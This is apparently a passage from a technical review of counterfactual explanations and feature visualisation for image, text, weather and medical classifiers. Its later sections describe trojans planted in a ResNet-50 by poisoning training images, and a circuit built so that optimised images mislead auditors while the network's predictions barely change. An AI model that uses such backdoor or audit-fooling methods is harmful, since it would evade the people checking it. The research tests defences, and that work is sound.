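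*CounterFlow* pairs each training image, x₀, with a similar image from the target class, x₁, and trains a network to predict the direction x₁ − x₀ at points along the straight line between them. A second loss rewards movement towards inputs that the classifier assigns to the target class. To make a counterfactual, the method follows the predicted directions from the original image, without step-by-step guidance or further optimisation. The paper reports state-of-the-art realism with much less computation. However, the classifier affects the result only through training, so explaining another classifier would require retraining the network.

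### Fluency in text

For text, a language model can play the part of p(x). It gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities measures the fluency of the whole text. A search for a counterfactual can then maximise

log p(y′ | text) + λ log p_LM(text),

where p_LM is the language model's probability. Words are discrete, so the search cannot move smoothly between them. It usually tries replacement words, sometimes after using the gradient to make a shortlist.

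Suppose a classifier labels "The film was dull" as negative, and the search may replace only the last word. The figures in this example are invented:

| Last word | Probability of "positive" | Language model's probability | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscar | 0.995 | 0.000001 | −0.005 | −1.39 | −138.2 |
| excellent | 0.97 | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.49 | −46.1 |
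| good | 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.11 | −0.40 | −30.1 |
| long | 0.30 | 0.06 | −1.20 | −1.49 | −29.3 |

Without the fluency term, the best choice is "Oscar". This suggests that the classifier associates the word with good reviews, but the word does not make a sensible sentence. With λ = 0.1, the best choice is "good". With λ = 10, it is "long", and the prediction does not flip.

The sum also favours short texts because every extra word lowers it, so an average per word is fairer when the length can change. A fluent text can also describe something impossible. For example, "The film lasted three minutes and ended four hours after it began" is grammatical and uses common words.

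### Removing rain from a forecast

A weather study allows a direct comparison between optimising an input and guiding a generative model. In *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) looked for small changes to the atmosphere that would reduce extreme rain. They used GenCast, a diffusion model that forecasts the weather in 12-hour steps. Although the task is forecasting rather than classification, the search is similar, and aims to lower the predicted average rainfall in a target area.

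The researchers used all 219 extreme-rain events over land in 2022 that passed a fixed threshold and that GenCast had forecast. Each target area extended 2° in every direction from the point of extreme rain. The changes affected only temperature and wind, one forecast step before the rain.

For direct optimisation they used AOWF, an existing attack on weather models, which adjusted the atmosphere over 50 gradient steps within a size limit. Their own method changes GenCast's sampling instead. At each noise level except the last, it moves the denoised estimate Ẑ a little in the direction that reduces the later rain:

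Z̃ = Ẑ − λ∇L,

where L is the average rainfall in the target area. They then took the changes found with GenCast and added them to the input of GraphCast, a forecasting model with a different design. Success here means the share of extreme-rain grid points that fell below the threshold.

| Method | Rain removed, GenCast | Success, GenCast | Rain removed, GraphCast | Success, GraphCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
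| Direct optimisation | 94.9% | 100% | 47.7% | 80.8% |
| Guidance, λ = 1,000 | 31.4% | 78.2% | 15.2% | 42.5% |
| Guidance, λ = 2,500 | 54.1% | 94.2% | 29.7% | 67.3% |
| Guidance, λ = 5,000 | 72.0% | 99.7% | 43.4% | 80.8% |
| Guidance, λ = 7,500 | 80.3% | 100% | 51.2% | 87.4% |
| Guidance, λ = 10,000 | 84.8% | 100% | 56.1% | 88.8% |

Direct optimisation had a stronger effect than guidance on GenCast, but lost half of that effect on GraphCast. Guidance removed more rain than direct optimisation on GraphCast only at the two highest settings. It kept a larger share of its GenCast effect than direct optimisation did at every setting except the lowest, and kept about two-thirds at λ = 10,000.

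In example maps from India and Mozambique, direct optimisation removed nearly all the rain from the target area with no visible effect nearby. Guidance moved some of it to neighbouring areas. Ueyama and colleagues consider the guided result more realistic, which seems reasonable, since moisture that does not fall in one place can fall in another.

However, the maps are misleading about direct optimisation, because much of the disturbance it causes outside the target area seems to be peculiar to GenCast. On that model, direct optimisation changed rainfall everywhere outside the target area about five times as much as guidance with λ = 7,500, measured by root-mean-square difference. A score for how well the pattern of extreme rain there was preserved, where 1 is perfect, was 0.47 to 0.58 for direct optimisation and at least 0.96 for guidance. On GraphCast, the same two sets of input changes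 disturbed rainfall outside the target area by almost equal amounts.

Direct optimisation made its largest changes high in the atmosphere, while guidance concentrated its changes in the low and middle levels, where extreme rain mostly forms. Guidance also kept GenCast's internal activations closer to those for real weather than direct optimisation did. The activation result is weaker evidence, because GenCast is both the model under study and the prior. An error in how it represents the atmosphere could affect the search and the check in the same way.

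Guidance also made smaller changes than direct optimisation at every setting, which may explain some of its advantage. Comparing the two methods at equal change sizes would show how much.

None of these checks tests whether the results obey a physical law. Both methods changed temperature but left the heights of the pressure surfaces unchanged, which breaks the relation between an air layer's temperature and its thickness. The violations may be small, but a learned prior cannot remove them if the search cannot adjust the heights. Ueyama and colleagues name a physics-based weather model as a more rigorous test, and warn that dynamically unbalanced changes may quickly die out in one.

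Direct optimisation can still find changes that work in more than one model. In *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis*, Vonich and Hakim (2024) adjusted GraphCast's starting conditions to improve its forecast of a real heatwave. They used no generative prior, yet cut the ten-day forecast error in the region by over 90%. The same starting conditions gave similar improvements in another model, Pangu-Weather, and the improvement remained after the researchers removed the small-scale changes. Their results may differ from those of Ueyama and colleagues because they aimed for weather that had happened, so a realistic route to it existed, whereas Ueyama and colleagues aimed for an outcome that may have had no such route.

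### Rare cases and physical consistency

Guidance can be faster than direct optimisation. In the rainfall study it took 8.4 seconds per event, compared with 14.1 for direct optimisation, because GenCast was already a diffusion model and the direct search needed more passes through it. To use guidance with an ordinary image classifier, researchers first have to train or find a suitable generative model.

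That model also needs enough examples of the cases that matter. *Physics-Informed Diffusion Model for Generating Synthetic Extreme Rare Weather Events Data* (Yakout, Maiti and colleagues, 2026) uses a satellite dataset of 140,514 examples, with 79,768 in the largest class and 202 in the most extreme class of tropical cyclone. Even a generator that learned these frequencies perfectly would make the largest class 395 times as probable as the extreme one, so a search that includes log p(x) would be biased towards ordinary storms. Likewise, a model trained on fogs no warmer than 24 °C would pull the search away from a physically possible fog at 27 °C. An optimised input may lack extreme features because of this bias, even if the classifier responds strongly to them.

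Yakout and colleagues try to improve the coverage of rare storms by specifying which class their diffusion model should generate. They report an average log-spectral distance of 4.5 dB between generated and real wind fields. This distance compares how much the fields vary at each scale, so a physically impossible field, such as one that does not conserve mass, can have the same spectrum as a real one.

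Small errors in a learned model can also matter more in a search than in ordinary use. Suppose an autoencoder for the fog data reproduces temperature and dewpoint to within 0.3 °C, and turns saturated air at 19 °C into air with a temperature of 18.8 °C and a dewpoint of 19.1 °C. The fog probability rises from 0.88 to 0.93, although a dewpoint above the temperature is impossible. Errors in the other direction lower the probability, so the search selects codes whose errors raise it. If the decoder produced the temperature T and a variable u, and calculated the dewpoint as T − e^u, no error in the network could make the air supersaturated.

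## Whether a realistic counterfactual still describes the classifier

An explanation of a classifier should describe that classifier, but the result of a constrained search also depends on the constraint. A realistic change in the counterfactual may therefore come from the constraint alone.

For example, the classifiers with weights (2, −1) and (0.5, 0.5) give the same score to every output of the generator that always gives the two radar cells equal values. The search therefore returns the same counterfactual for both, which doesn't show that the first classifier subtracts the second cell.

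Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, used three methods to change an image of a handwritten 9 so that a small network would classify it as a 7. Wachter's method gave an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. A method that seeks high confidence and ignores distance gave something like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches the codes of a VAE, gave a plausible 7. The network classified all three as sevens with very high confidence, so its predictions cannot show which image describes it best. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that REVISE relies on the VAE to learn what realistic data look like, and that the plausible 7 may reflect what the VAE has learned.

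The usual evaluations would not detect this. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) finds that earlier work on images mostly measured how small the change was and how realistic the result looked.

The network does label the plausible 7 as a 7, so the counterfactual still describes the network accurately. The problem is that the VAE may have left out other facts about the network.

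### A marker that the generator cannot draw

Chest X-rays usually carry a laterality marker, a small letter or token that shows which side of the body is which. Its style varies between hospitals. Suppose someone trains a disease classifier on X-rays from two hospitals, and most of the sick patients come from one of them. The classifier's logit is

z = 4m + s − 2,

where m is 1 if the X-ray carries that hospital's marker and 0 if it does not, and s is the amount of shadow in the lungs, in standard deviations above the healthy average.

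| X-ray | m | s | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy lungs, no marker | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Healthy lungs, marker added | 1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Cloudy lungs, no marker | 0 | 2.1 | 0.52 |

Hiding parts of an X-ray explains little if the classifier labels it healthy, as *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out for images without tumours. The counterfactual has to add something, so the result depends on what the generator can draw. An autoencoder that blurs away small letters cannot produce the counterfactual in the second row of the table, and a search over its codes clouds the lungs instead. A radiologist would probably conclude that the classifier responds to disease in the lungs. That is only partly true, because the marker affects the prediction as much as four standard deviations of shadow.

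A generator can also make a classifier appear to have a fault it doesn't have. If the generator was trained on images from the same two hospitals, it may add the marker whenever it adds cloudiness to the lungs, even if the classifier ignores markers. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) warns that image generators can reproduce such spurious correlations.

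Real classifiers do respond to markers. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, a network correctly identified the source of 99.95% of 22,062 X-rays from one hospital system, and laterality labels were particularly influential. For *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained COVID-19 classifiers the same way as several published ones. The positive X-rays came from journal figures and websites, and the negative ones from a single American hospital. The classifiers lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

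DeGrave and colleagues also trained GANs to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The GANs changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they often added or removed laterality markers too, so some generators can draw markers. These GANs learned from the datasets and not from the classifiers, so their images show what a classifier could have used. The classifiers assigned the altered images to the new class, and the researchers concluded that the GANs had altered most of the features the classifiers used. That conclusion seems too strong, because the change to the lungs alone might have been enough to flip the prediction.

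In a more convincing test, they swapped the markers between positive and negative X-rays. The predictions moved in the expected direction, and by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

### Inputs the classifier will never meet

Defenders of realistic counterfactuals can reply that unconstrained counterfactuals describe behaviour on inputs the classifier will never receive. The two radar classifiers give the same logit for every real storm, so a forecaster who uses them only on real storms can treat them as interchangeable.

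This reply doesn't justify the missing marker, because markers appear on real X-rays. It also holds only if future inputs resemble the training data. Suppose both radar cells should read 1, but the first one fails and reports 0. The logit falls from 1 to −1 with weights (2, −1), but only to 0.5 with weights (0.5, 0.5), so the difference in weights that the generator hid now changes the forecast.

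How much this matters depends on what the counterfactual is for. Someone auditing the X-ray classifier wants to find the marker, and would also want to know about the failed radar cell, but a search restricted to realistic inputs can miss both.

Someone refused a loan needs a change she can make. As long as the bank's actual classifier accepts the changed application, it matters little to her whether the classifier or a constraint made the change realistic. But if the constraint hides the classifier's use of her postcode, she may lose a good reason to challenge the decision.

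A scientist looking for a hypothesis about a disease may not need the classifier. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) compares images of healthy people and patients, separates the factors the two groups share from those specific to each, and swaps only the specific ones. The result is less sensitive to a classifier's biases, which the paper presents as an advantage. It would be a disadvantage for an auditor, since the audit is meant to find those biases. The method also does not remove biases in the data. If patients' X-rays carry a different marker, the marker is one of the factors specific to patients.

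### What the classifier itself would generate

Altmeyer and colleagues want a counterfactual to be only as plausible as the classifier permits. They call a counterfactual plausible if it could have come from p(x | y′), the true distribution of inputs in the target class y′. They call it faithful if it could have come from p_θ(x | y′), the distribution the classifier with weights θ has implicitly learned.

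A classifier does not output such a distribution, so they construct one from its logits. They define the energy E(x | y′) as minus the logit of the target class, and treat inputs with low energy as likely. To draw a sample, they start from a random input and repeat the step

x ← x − (ε²/2)∇E(x | y′) + εr,

where ε sets the step size and r is random noise. This is an ordinary search for a class extreme with noise added. A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance to these samples, and its implausibility is its average distance to real examples of the target class.

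Their method, ECCCo, minimises

ℓ(f(x′), y′) + λ₁d(x, x′) + λ₂E(x′ | y′) + λ₃Ω(x′).

The first two terms are those of an ordinary counterfactual search, and the third favours inputs that the classifier itself would generate. The last, Ω, penalises uncertain predictions. It relies on conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to find how low the probability of a correct label usually gets. If this threshold is 0.3, an input with class probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gets both labels, and one with 0.9 and 0.1 gets only the first. Ω is a smooth measure of how many labels an input gets beyond a set limit.

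The table shows results on California housing data, and lower values are better throughout. One group of classifiers was trained in the ordinary way, and the other consisted of joint energy models, which learn to generate realistic inputs as well as classify them. ECCCo+ is a version of ECCCo that searches only along the main directions in which the data vary.

| Method | Unfaithfulness, ordinary | Implausibility, ordinary | Unfaithfulness, joint energy | Implausibility, joint energy |
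|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

REVISE's implausibility is nearly the same for two very different kinds of classifier (0.58 and 0.59), which suggests that its realism comes mostly from the VAE. ECCCo's implausibility falls from 1.94 to 0.69 for the same two classifiers, as expected if its results depend on what the classifier has learned.

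The evidence that ECCCo is more faithful is weaker. For ordinary classifiers, its unfaithfulness was only 9% lower than Wachter's method, and for one network trained on handwritten digits the two scored 0.248 and 0.249. The measure also uses the energy that ECCCo minimises, so we would expect it to have some advantage. Nearly all of the improvement on the housing data came from the energy term. For ordinary classifiers, unfaithfulness rose to 4.03 without that term, but only to 3.70 without the conformal penalty.

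The definition itself also has a problem. Class probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same function of x to every logit changes the energy but not the predictions. Suppose the fog classifier has a logit of 2(D − T + 1) for fog and 0 for no fog. Between −40 and 40 °C, the most likely "fog" under p_θ is then air at −40 °C with a dewpoint of 40 °C. If we subtract (T − 10)² + (D − 10)² from both logits, the most likely fog moves to T = 9, D = 11. The two versions would therefore have different faithful counterfactuals, and training for accuracy alone does not favour either version. Joint energy models also learn to fit the distribution of the data, so the definition makes more sense for them.

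Researchers have not agreed on a replacement. *Looking in the mirror* (2025), which introduces another method for image classifiers, says researchers are still investigating what a good counterfactual requires. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) includes realism in its definition of faithfulness. Under that definition, a faithful counterfactual must lie on the data manifold, the classifier must assign the same new class to realistic images near it, and the change must be nearly parallel to the classifier's local gradient.

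These conditions can conflict. The radar classifier has weights (2, −1), but the only realistic direction is (1, 1). The cosine of the angle between them is 0.32, where 1 would mean parallel, so that classifier would have no faithful counterfactual. In practice, the paper tests whether a retrained model also changes its prediction. This test would not reveal the missing marker in the X-ray example, because a retrained classifier would probably learn to use the marker too.

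### Training a classifier that needs no constraint

Instead of constraining the search, one can train the classifier differently, so that a plain search already gives realistic inputs. Adversarial training chooses the weights that minimise

E[max ℓ(x + δ, y)], with the maximum over all changes δ no longer than ε.

For each training image, the algorithm finds a small change that raises the loss as much as possible, then trains the network to give the changed image its original label.

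In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet in this way. They then took blurry random seeds, drawn from a normal distribution fitted to each class's photographs, and adjusted them for 60 steps to raise the class score. The search produced recognisable images of many classes without a generator or smoothness penalty.

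The images scored 259 on the Inception Score, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading generator at the time. This score is higher when a separate classifier labels the images confidently. On the Fréchet distance, they scored much worse (36.0 against 7.4). Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which also make the scoring network confident. The main drawback was the robust classifier's accuracy, which was only 45%, compared with about 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50. *MAGIC* (2022) uses a milder "quasi-robust" classifier, trained against smaller changes, to keep accuracy high.

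*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* offers an explanation for this effect of robust training. It proves that the off-manifold part of very small random noise has no effect on a classifier exactly when the classifier's gradient lies along the manifold. It then argues that robust training removes off-manifold sensitivity first, because doing so does not reduce accuracy.

In the radar example, replacing the weights (2, −1) with (0.5, 0.5) removes the off-manifold sensitivity without changing the logit of any real storm. It also reduces a penalty of λ(w₁² + w₂²), a simple form of robust training, from 5λ to 0.5λ. Shrinking the weights further would reduce the penalty again, but the classifier would respond less to real differences between storms.

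Experiments on CIFAR-10 showed the same sequence. As the researchers strengthened the penalty, the networks first became less sensitive to off-manifold noise, while their sensitivity along the manifold stayed roughly constant. At stronger penalties, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients looked most like those of a diffusion model when the penalty was of intermediate strength. The researchers acknowledge having no rigorous proof that robust training behaves this way.

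Realistic gradients do not mean that the classifier uses the right features. Changing a 200-pixel marker from black to white alters an image by √200 ≈ 14 in Euclidean distance, but the ImageNet training in Santurkar et al. covered changes of only up to 3. Robust training would therefore not stop a classifier from relying on such a marker. One of their robust classifiers, trained to distinguish horses from zebras, seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky. A plain search revealed this association, which a generator could have hidden.

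Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, put the counterfactuals themselves into training:

1. Choose some training examples and a random target class for each.
2. Search for counterfactuals against the current weights.
3. Raise the energy of the finished counterfactuals and lower that of real examples of the target class, so that the classifier learns to tell them apart.
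4. Use early, slightly changed versions from the search as adversarial examples, with their original labels.
5. Update the weights, and repeat with new counterfactuals.

Users can also list features that must not change, such as age. The training then ignores differences in those features, which makes the classifier more likely to rely on other features. The table compares the results with those of ordinary training. Implausibility again means the average distance to real examples, and cost is the size of the change needed when some features are fixed.

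| Dataset | Implausibility | Cost | Searches that succeeded, ordinary → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric circles (synthetic) | −59% | −43% | 51% → 100% |
| California housing | −11% | −44% | 100% → 100% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −66% | 100% → 94% |
| Credit card defaults | −10% | +18% | 100% → 72% |
| Census income | no clear change | no clear change | 99% → 68% |
| Handwritten digits | −6% | +35% | 100% → 100% |

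The gains on real data are modest, and the method takes longer to train. Accuracy on unaltered data was largely unaffected, except on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, where it fell substantially. The researchers suspect that the ordinary classifier's accuracy there depended on meaningless associations.

They also tried different counterfactual methods in step 2. ECCCo generally gave the largest improvements, while REVISE gave smaller ones and sometimes increased implausibility. This supports the argument against surrogates, because training on counterfactuals whose realism comes from a VAE can do little to correct the classifier's own faults.

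All these methods produce a new classifier, so they cannot explain decisions that the old one has already made. Retraining might change the radar classifier's weights from (2, −1) to (0.5, 0.5), which would fix the counterfactuals but not show how the old weights responded to a failed cell. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals* similarly objects that explanations are meant to explain any classifier, robust or not.

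### Checks on a constrained result

The most direct check is to run the search with and without the constraint. When the classifier has many inputs, the unconstrained result may be unreadable noise, but one can still calculate how much of the gradient's squared length lies in directions the generator can produce. For the radar generator, this share is 10% with weights (2, −1) and 100% with weights (0.5, 0.5). A low share means the constraint hides much of the classifier's sensitivity, although that sensitivity may not matter on real data.

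Another useful check is to compare the classifier's predictions for an image and its reconstruction. If the autoencoder erases the marker from an X-ray with healthy lungs, the predicted probability of disease drops from 0.88 to 0.12 before the search begins. The drop shows that the generator has lost something the classifier uses, even if nobody suspected the marker. An X-ray without the marker would show no such drop, so the check needs images from every hospital.

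In *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021) move an X-ray's autoencoder code z along the gradient of the classifier's output and decode the result. They warn that a decoder that is not expressive enough cannot represent the features the classifier uses. They also varied the code's size when explaining predictions of an enlarged heart. Small codes changed the heart's size smoothly, but very small ones lost details such as ribs. Large codes produced spotty changes that seemed unrelated to the disease.

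They chose a medium code size, partly because the results looked better, but the changes from larger codes overlapped more with the regions experts had marked. Those changes may have been closer to what the classifier used, so choosing a generator by eye can favour plausibility over faithfulness.

Cohen and colleagues also replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. The maps of where the image changed soon stopped resembling the originals, and did so faster than maps from three standard attribution methods. If a counterfactual stays the same when the weights are randomised, the constraint probably produced it. Passing the test, which means changing, is weaker evidence than failing it. In the marker example, a randomised classifier would no longer favour cloudy lungs, so the counterfactual would change and pass the test even though the marker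 was still missing from it.

Higher faithfulness scores do not prove that a generator is good. *GRAIL* (2026), which explains classifications of time series, finds that a more powerful generator can raise measured faithfulness while blurring the contrast between realistic and unrealistic changes that the measure depends on. The paper therefore tests the generator directly by checking whether held-out observations fall within its predicted ranges as often as they should. The error was 0.23 to 0.40, where 0 is perfect, on the kinds of data for which the explanations had seemed most faithful.

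An auditor who already suspects a feature can paste it into a real image and pass the image through the generator to see whether the feature survives. If it disappears, no search over that generator's codes can show it, and the auditor has to test the classifier on the edited image itself, as DeGrave and colleagues did with their swaps. *RoentMod* allows this kind of test for diseases by adding a finding of the user's choice to a real chest X-ray. Radiologists judged 93% of its images realistic, and the edits showed that classifiers covering several diseases use signs of one disease as a shortcut to predicting another. Because the user chooses every change, this kind of test cannot reveal a feature that nobody thought to try.

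## Tests with people, planted faults and laboratory experiments

Climate scientists could judge the optimised El Niño map because they already knew what El Niño looks like. An auditor usually has no known answer to compare with, so some researchers have set up tests that do have one, for example by planting a fault in a classifier and seeing whether other people can find it. Protein designers can go further and make the optimised input in a laboratory.

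### Predicting how a network responds

If an optimised image shows what a hidden unit responds to, someone who has seen it should be able to predict the unit's response to a new photograph. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on Inception V1, a mid-2010s ImageNet classifier, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine images optimised with Olah and colleagues' method to activate a unit strongly, and nine optimised to minimise its activation. They then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit strongly. In another condition, the reference images were real photographs with very high or very low activations.

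The ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% of the time with photographs. Guessing would give 50%. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. The gap in accuracy was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, who chose correctly 72% of the time with optimised images and 91% with photographs. Experts did not do significantly better than lay people.

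The photographs had an advantage because the images in the question were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant to show how a network handles natural inputs. That is reasonable, but it means the test does not measure whether an optimised image shows something that photographs lack. The test was also about as easy as possible, since the two photographs in the question came from opposite extremes of the unit's activation. People would probably score below 82% on more typical pairs.

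Real photographs can't separate features that usually appear together, like dumbbells and arms, but optimised images are supposed to. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether optimised images help with this. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. For a dumbbell unit, they might have to decide whether hiding the arm or the metal bar would reduce the activation more.

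The study used 323 crowd workers, and each saw only one type of reference image:

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Optimised images | 67% |
| Photographs, partly blurred photographs, or photographs mixed with optimised images | 66–67% |

The margins of error are three to five percentage points, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer optimised images to photographs. Their benefit over no references was also small. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered was right 63% of the time, without any knowledge of the unit. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the crowd workers.

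A square of fixed size can hide several features at once or only part of one, which may have lowered the scores in every condition. Both studies also tested hidden units and a single visualisation method, so their results provide little evidence about inputs optimised for a class or with a generative prior.

Later work has questioned the photographs too. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, point out that an example can activate a unit strongly even if the unit contributes little to the prediction. They instead choose real examples in which the unit has high relevance, meaning that layerwise relevance propagation attributes a large share of a particular prediction to it. For a unit that seems to represent fur, they look for the images in which it contributes most to the prediction "dog",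 and the same unit can have different examples for another class. This method seems better suited to explaining a classifier's decisions, although it can only show features that appear in the available images.

User studies of counterfactuals can also ask for opinions, which have no right answer. In the study by Liedeker and colleagues, each participant saw 12 counterfactuals as tables with the changed values highlighted. They used a four-point scale to answer questions such as whether the explanation was satisfying. They did not have to predict what the classifier would do with another case, so a high rating does not show that a participant had learned anything true about the classifier.

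### Faults planted in a classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 faults in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each fault, called a trojan, makes the network give a particular wrong label when a trigger is present. The researchers planted them by altering or relabelling a few training images and then training the network for two more passes through the data. There were four triggers of each type:

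| Type of trigger | Example | Training images changed per trigger | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small picture pasted into the image | A smiley makes any image a "bullfrog" | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| A style applied to the whole image | Elephant skin makes any image "ice cream" | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| An object already in the photograph | A fork makes any image a "cicada" | About 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

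The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a normal test would give little sign of the faults.

Casper and colleagues then used nine methods to create images or patches that push the network towards each wrong label. Each method made 100 images per trigger. Participants saw the ten with the best scores and had to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A hundred people judged each method, and another hundred saw the images from all nine methods together.

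No single method let people identify the triggers more than half the time on average, and none worked for the style triggers. Some methods add only a small patch to an image, which may be a poor way to show a texture that covers the whole image. Combining all nine methods gave the best overall result, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

All the methods were tested on the same faults, so their results can be compared. Searching over an image's frequency components, which Olah and colleagues do to reduce noise, was among the least successful methods. Optimising the class output worked better when a small network produced the image. Two methods that used an image generator to make adversarial patches also did well.

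SNAFUE did too. It starts with these generated patches, finds natural images that produce similar activations in the classifier, pastes them into other photographs and keeps the natural images that are best at causing the wrong prediction. People can therefore see a real object instead of an odd synthetic one.

Forks, apples and strawberries are common objects, so a generator trained on photographs can probably draw something like them. This may be why the generators succeeded here, whereas in the chest X-ray example a generator hid the marker that the classifier used. The experiment does not show what happens when the fault depends on something the generator can't draw.

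The test was in some ways easier than a real audit, because a real auditor has no list of eight possible faults and planted triggers tend to have unusually strong associations with their labels. Casper and colleagues also warn that 12 triggers and one survey format are a narrow basis for judging a method. Still, a clear advantage of the optimised images was that they required no images containing the trigger. The researchers gave 16 attribution methods images that did contain it, and most struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector.

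### Networks built to produce misleading images

Casper and colleagues planted faults for people to find. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) instead altered networks to make the optimised images misleading while keeping the predictions almost the same.

Their first method adds a small circuit to Inception V1. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. The researchers train a separate classifier, E, to output 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an image from an optimisation run. In simplified form, they then build a new unit A:

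B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Here k is a large constant. With k = 100, D = 3 and F = 7, a natural photograph gives B = 0 and C = 7, so A behaves like the feather unit. During optimisation, B = 3 and C = 0, so A behaves like the doughnut unit. Someone who optimises an image for A will see a doughnut, although A responds to feathers in every photograph.

E distinguished the search's images from natural ones with 99.49% accuracy. This is easy because the search starts from noise and its images never look natural. Geirhos and colleagues used copies of the circuit to swap the optimised images of all the units in the last layer, and the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small modification, the circuit could also make the search produce an arbitrary picture, such as the Mona Lisa.

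The second method needs no classifier. It adds a response that is zero for natural images and becomes positive only when the activation exceeds any seen in those images. Optimised images usually reach such activations, so the added response then dominates the optimisation. In a ResNet-50, this made the optimised images for all 512 units in a layer nearly identical, with no change in accuracy.

The fog classifier gives a simple version of the second method. Someone could add a term to its logit that is zero whenever the dewpoint is no higher than the temperature, and otherwise rewards temperatures close to 35 °C. Forecasts for ordinary air would stay the same, but an unconstrained search would go past saturation and then move toward 35 °C. A search with the hard constraint D ≤ T would never activate the added term.

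Constraints could therefore protect an audit against some kinds of manipulation. They would protect less against the first method, because a builder who knew how the auditor's search worked could train E to recognise its results. Those results would be harder to recognise the more closely they resembled real data.

Most networks contain no such circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered Inception V1. They optimised images for its classes and compared the activations in each layer with those for real photographs. On their scale, 0 means that an optimised cat image is no more similar to a real cat photograph than photographs of different classes are to each other, and 1 means that it is as similar as another real cat photograph. The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

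Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes natural ones, which seems too strong. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiment used optimised images to predict how hidden units would respond to photographs, and did much better than chance, although the experiment did not test this for classes. The low similarity supports a narrower conclusion, that the network can process an optimised image and a photograph very differently and still give them the same class score.

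### When an optimum can predict other responses

Geirhos and colleagues also make a mathematical argument. They suppose that a perfect search gives us the inputs with the highest and lowest outputs, along with those outputs, and ask how well we can then predict the output for any other input.

Take two classifiers of the two radar cells, with the cells' values a and b scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

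f₁ = 0.9a + 0.1b

f₂ = 0.1a + 0.9b

Both functions have their maximum of 1 at a = b = 1 and their minimum of 0 at a = b = 0, so the searches return the same results. But for a = 1 and b = 0, f₁ gives 0.9 and f₂ gives 0.1. Nobody could tell from the optimised inputs which of these values is right.

Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, including trained ones, no method of predicting outputs from the two optima can guarantee a better prediction than always guessing halfway between the highest and lowest outputs. No such method can even guarantee to tell whether a new input's output is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Reliable predictions are possible if the function is known to be constant, or linear with just one input.

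The radar example also suggests that physical laws might make optimised inputs more informative by reducing the ways in which data can vary. In the example, a and b are equal in every real storm, so the storms vary along a single line and both classifiers output a. Someone who knew this and knew that the classifier was linear could predict its output for every real storm from the two optima. However, actual storms vary in far more than one way, and neural networks are not linear.

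The proof is about guarantees, so it does not show that optimised images are usually misleading. It also assumes that a researcher sees only the two extremes, whereas people often use several seeds, real examples and other explanation methods. Geirhos and colleagues consider the images useful and recommend them for exploring a network, but not for confirming a claim about it. They also recommend combining them with real examples, but note that someone can also manipulate which real examples activate a unit most strongly.

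*VITAL* (2025) aims to make optimised images easier to understand by aligning them with the distribution of real images. This may bring the activations they produce closer to those produced by photographs. The alignment doesn't remove the theoretical problem, because two networks can still share an optimum and differ elsewhere.

### Expert review of medical images

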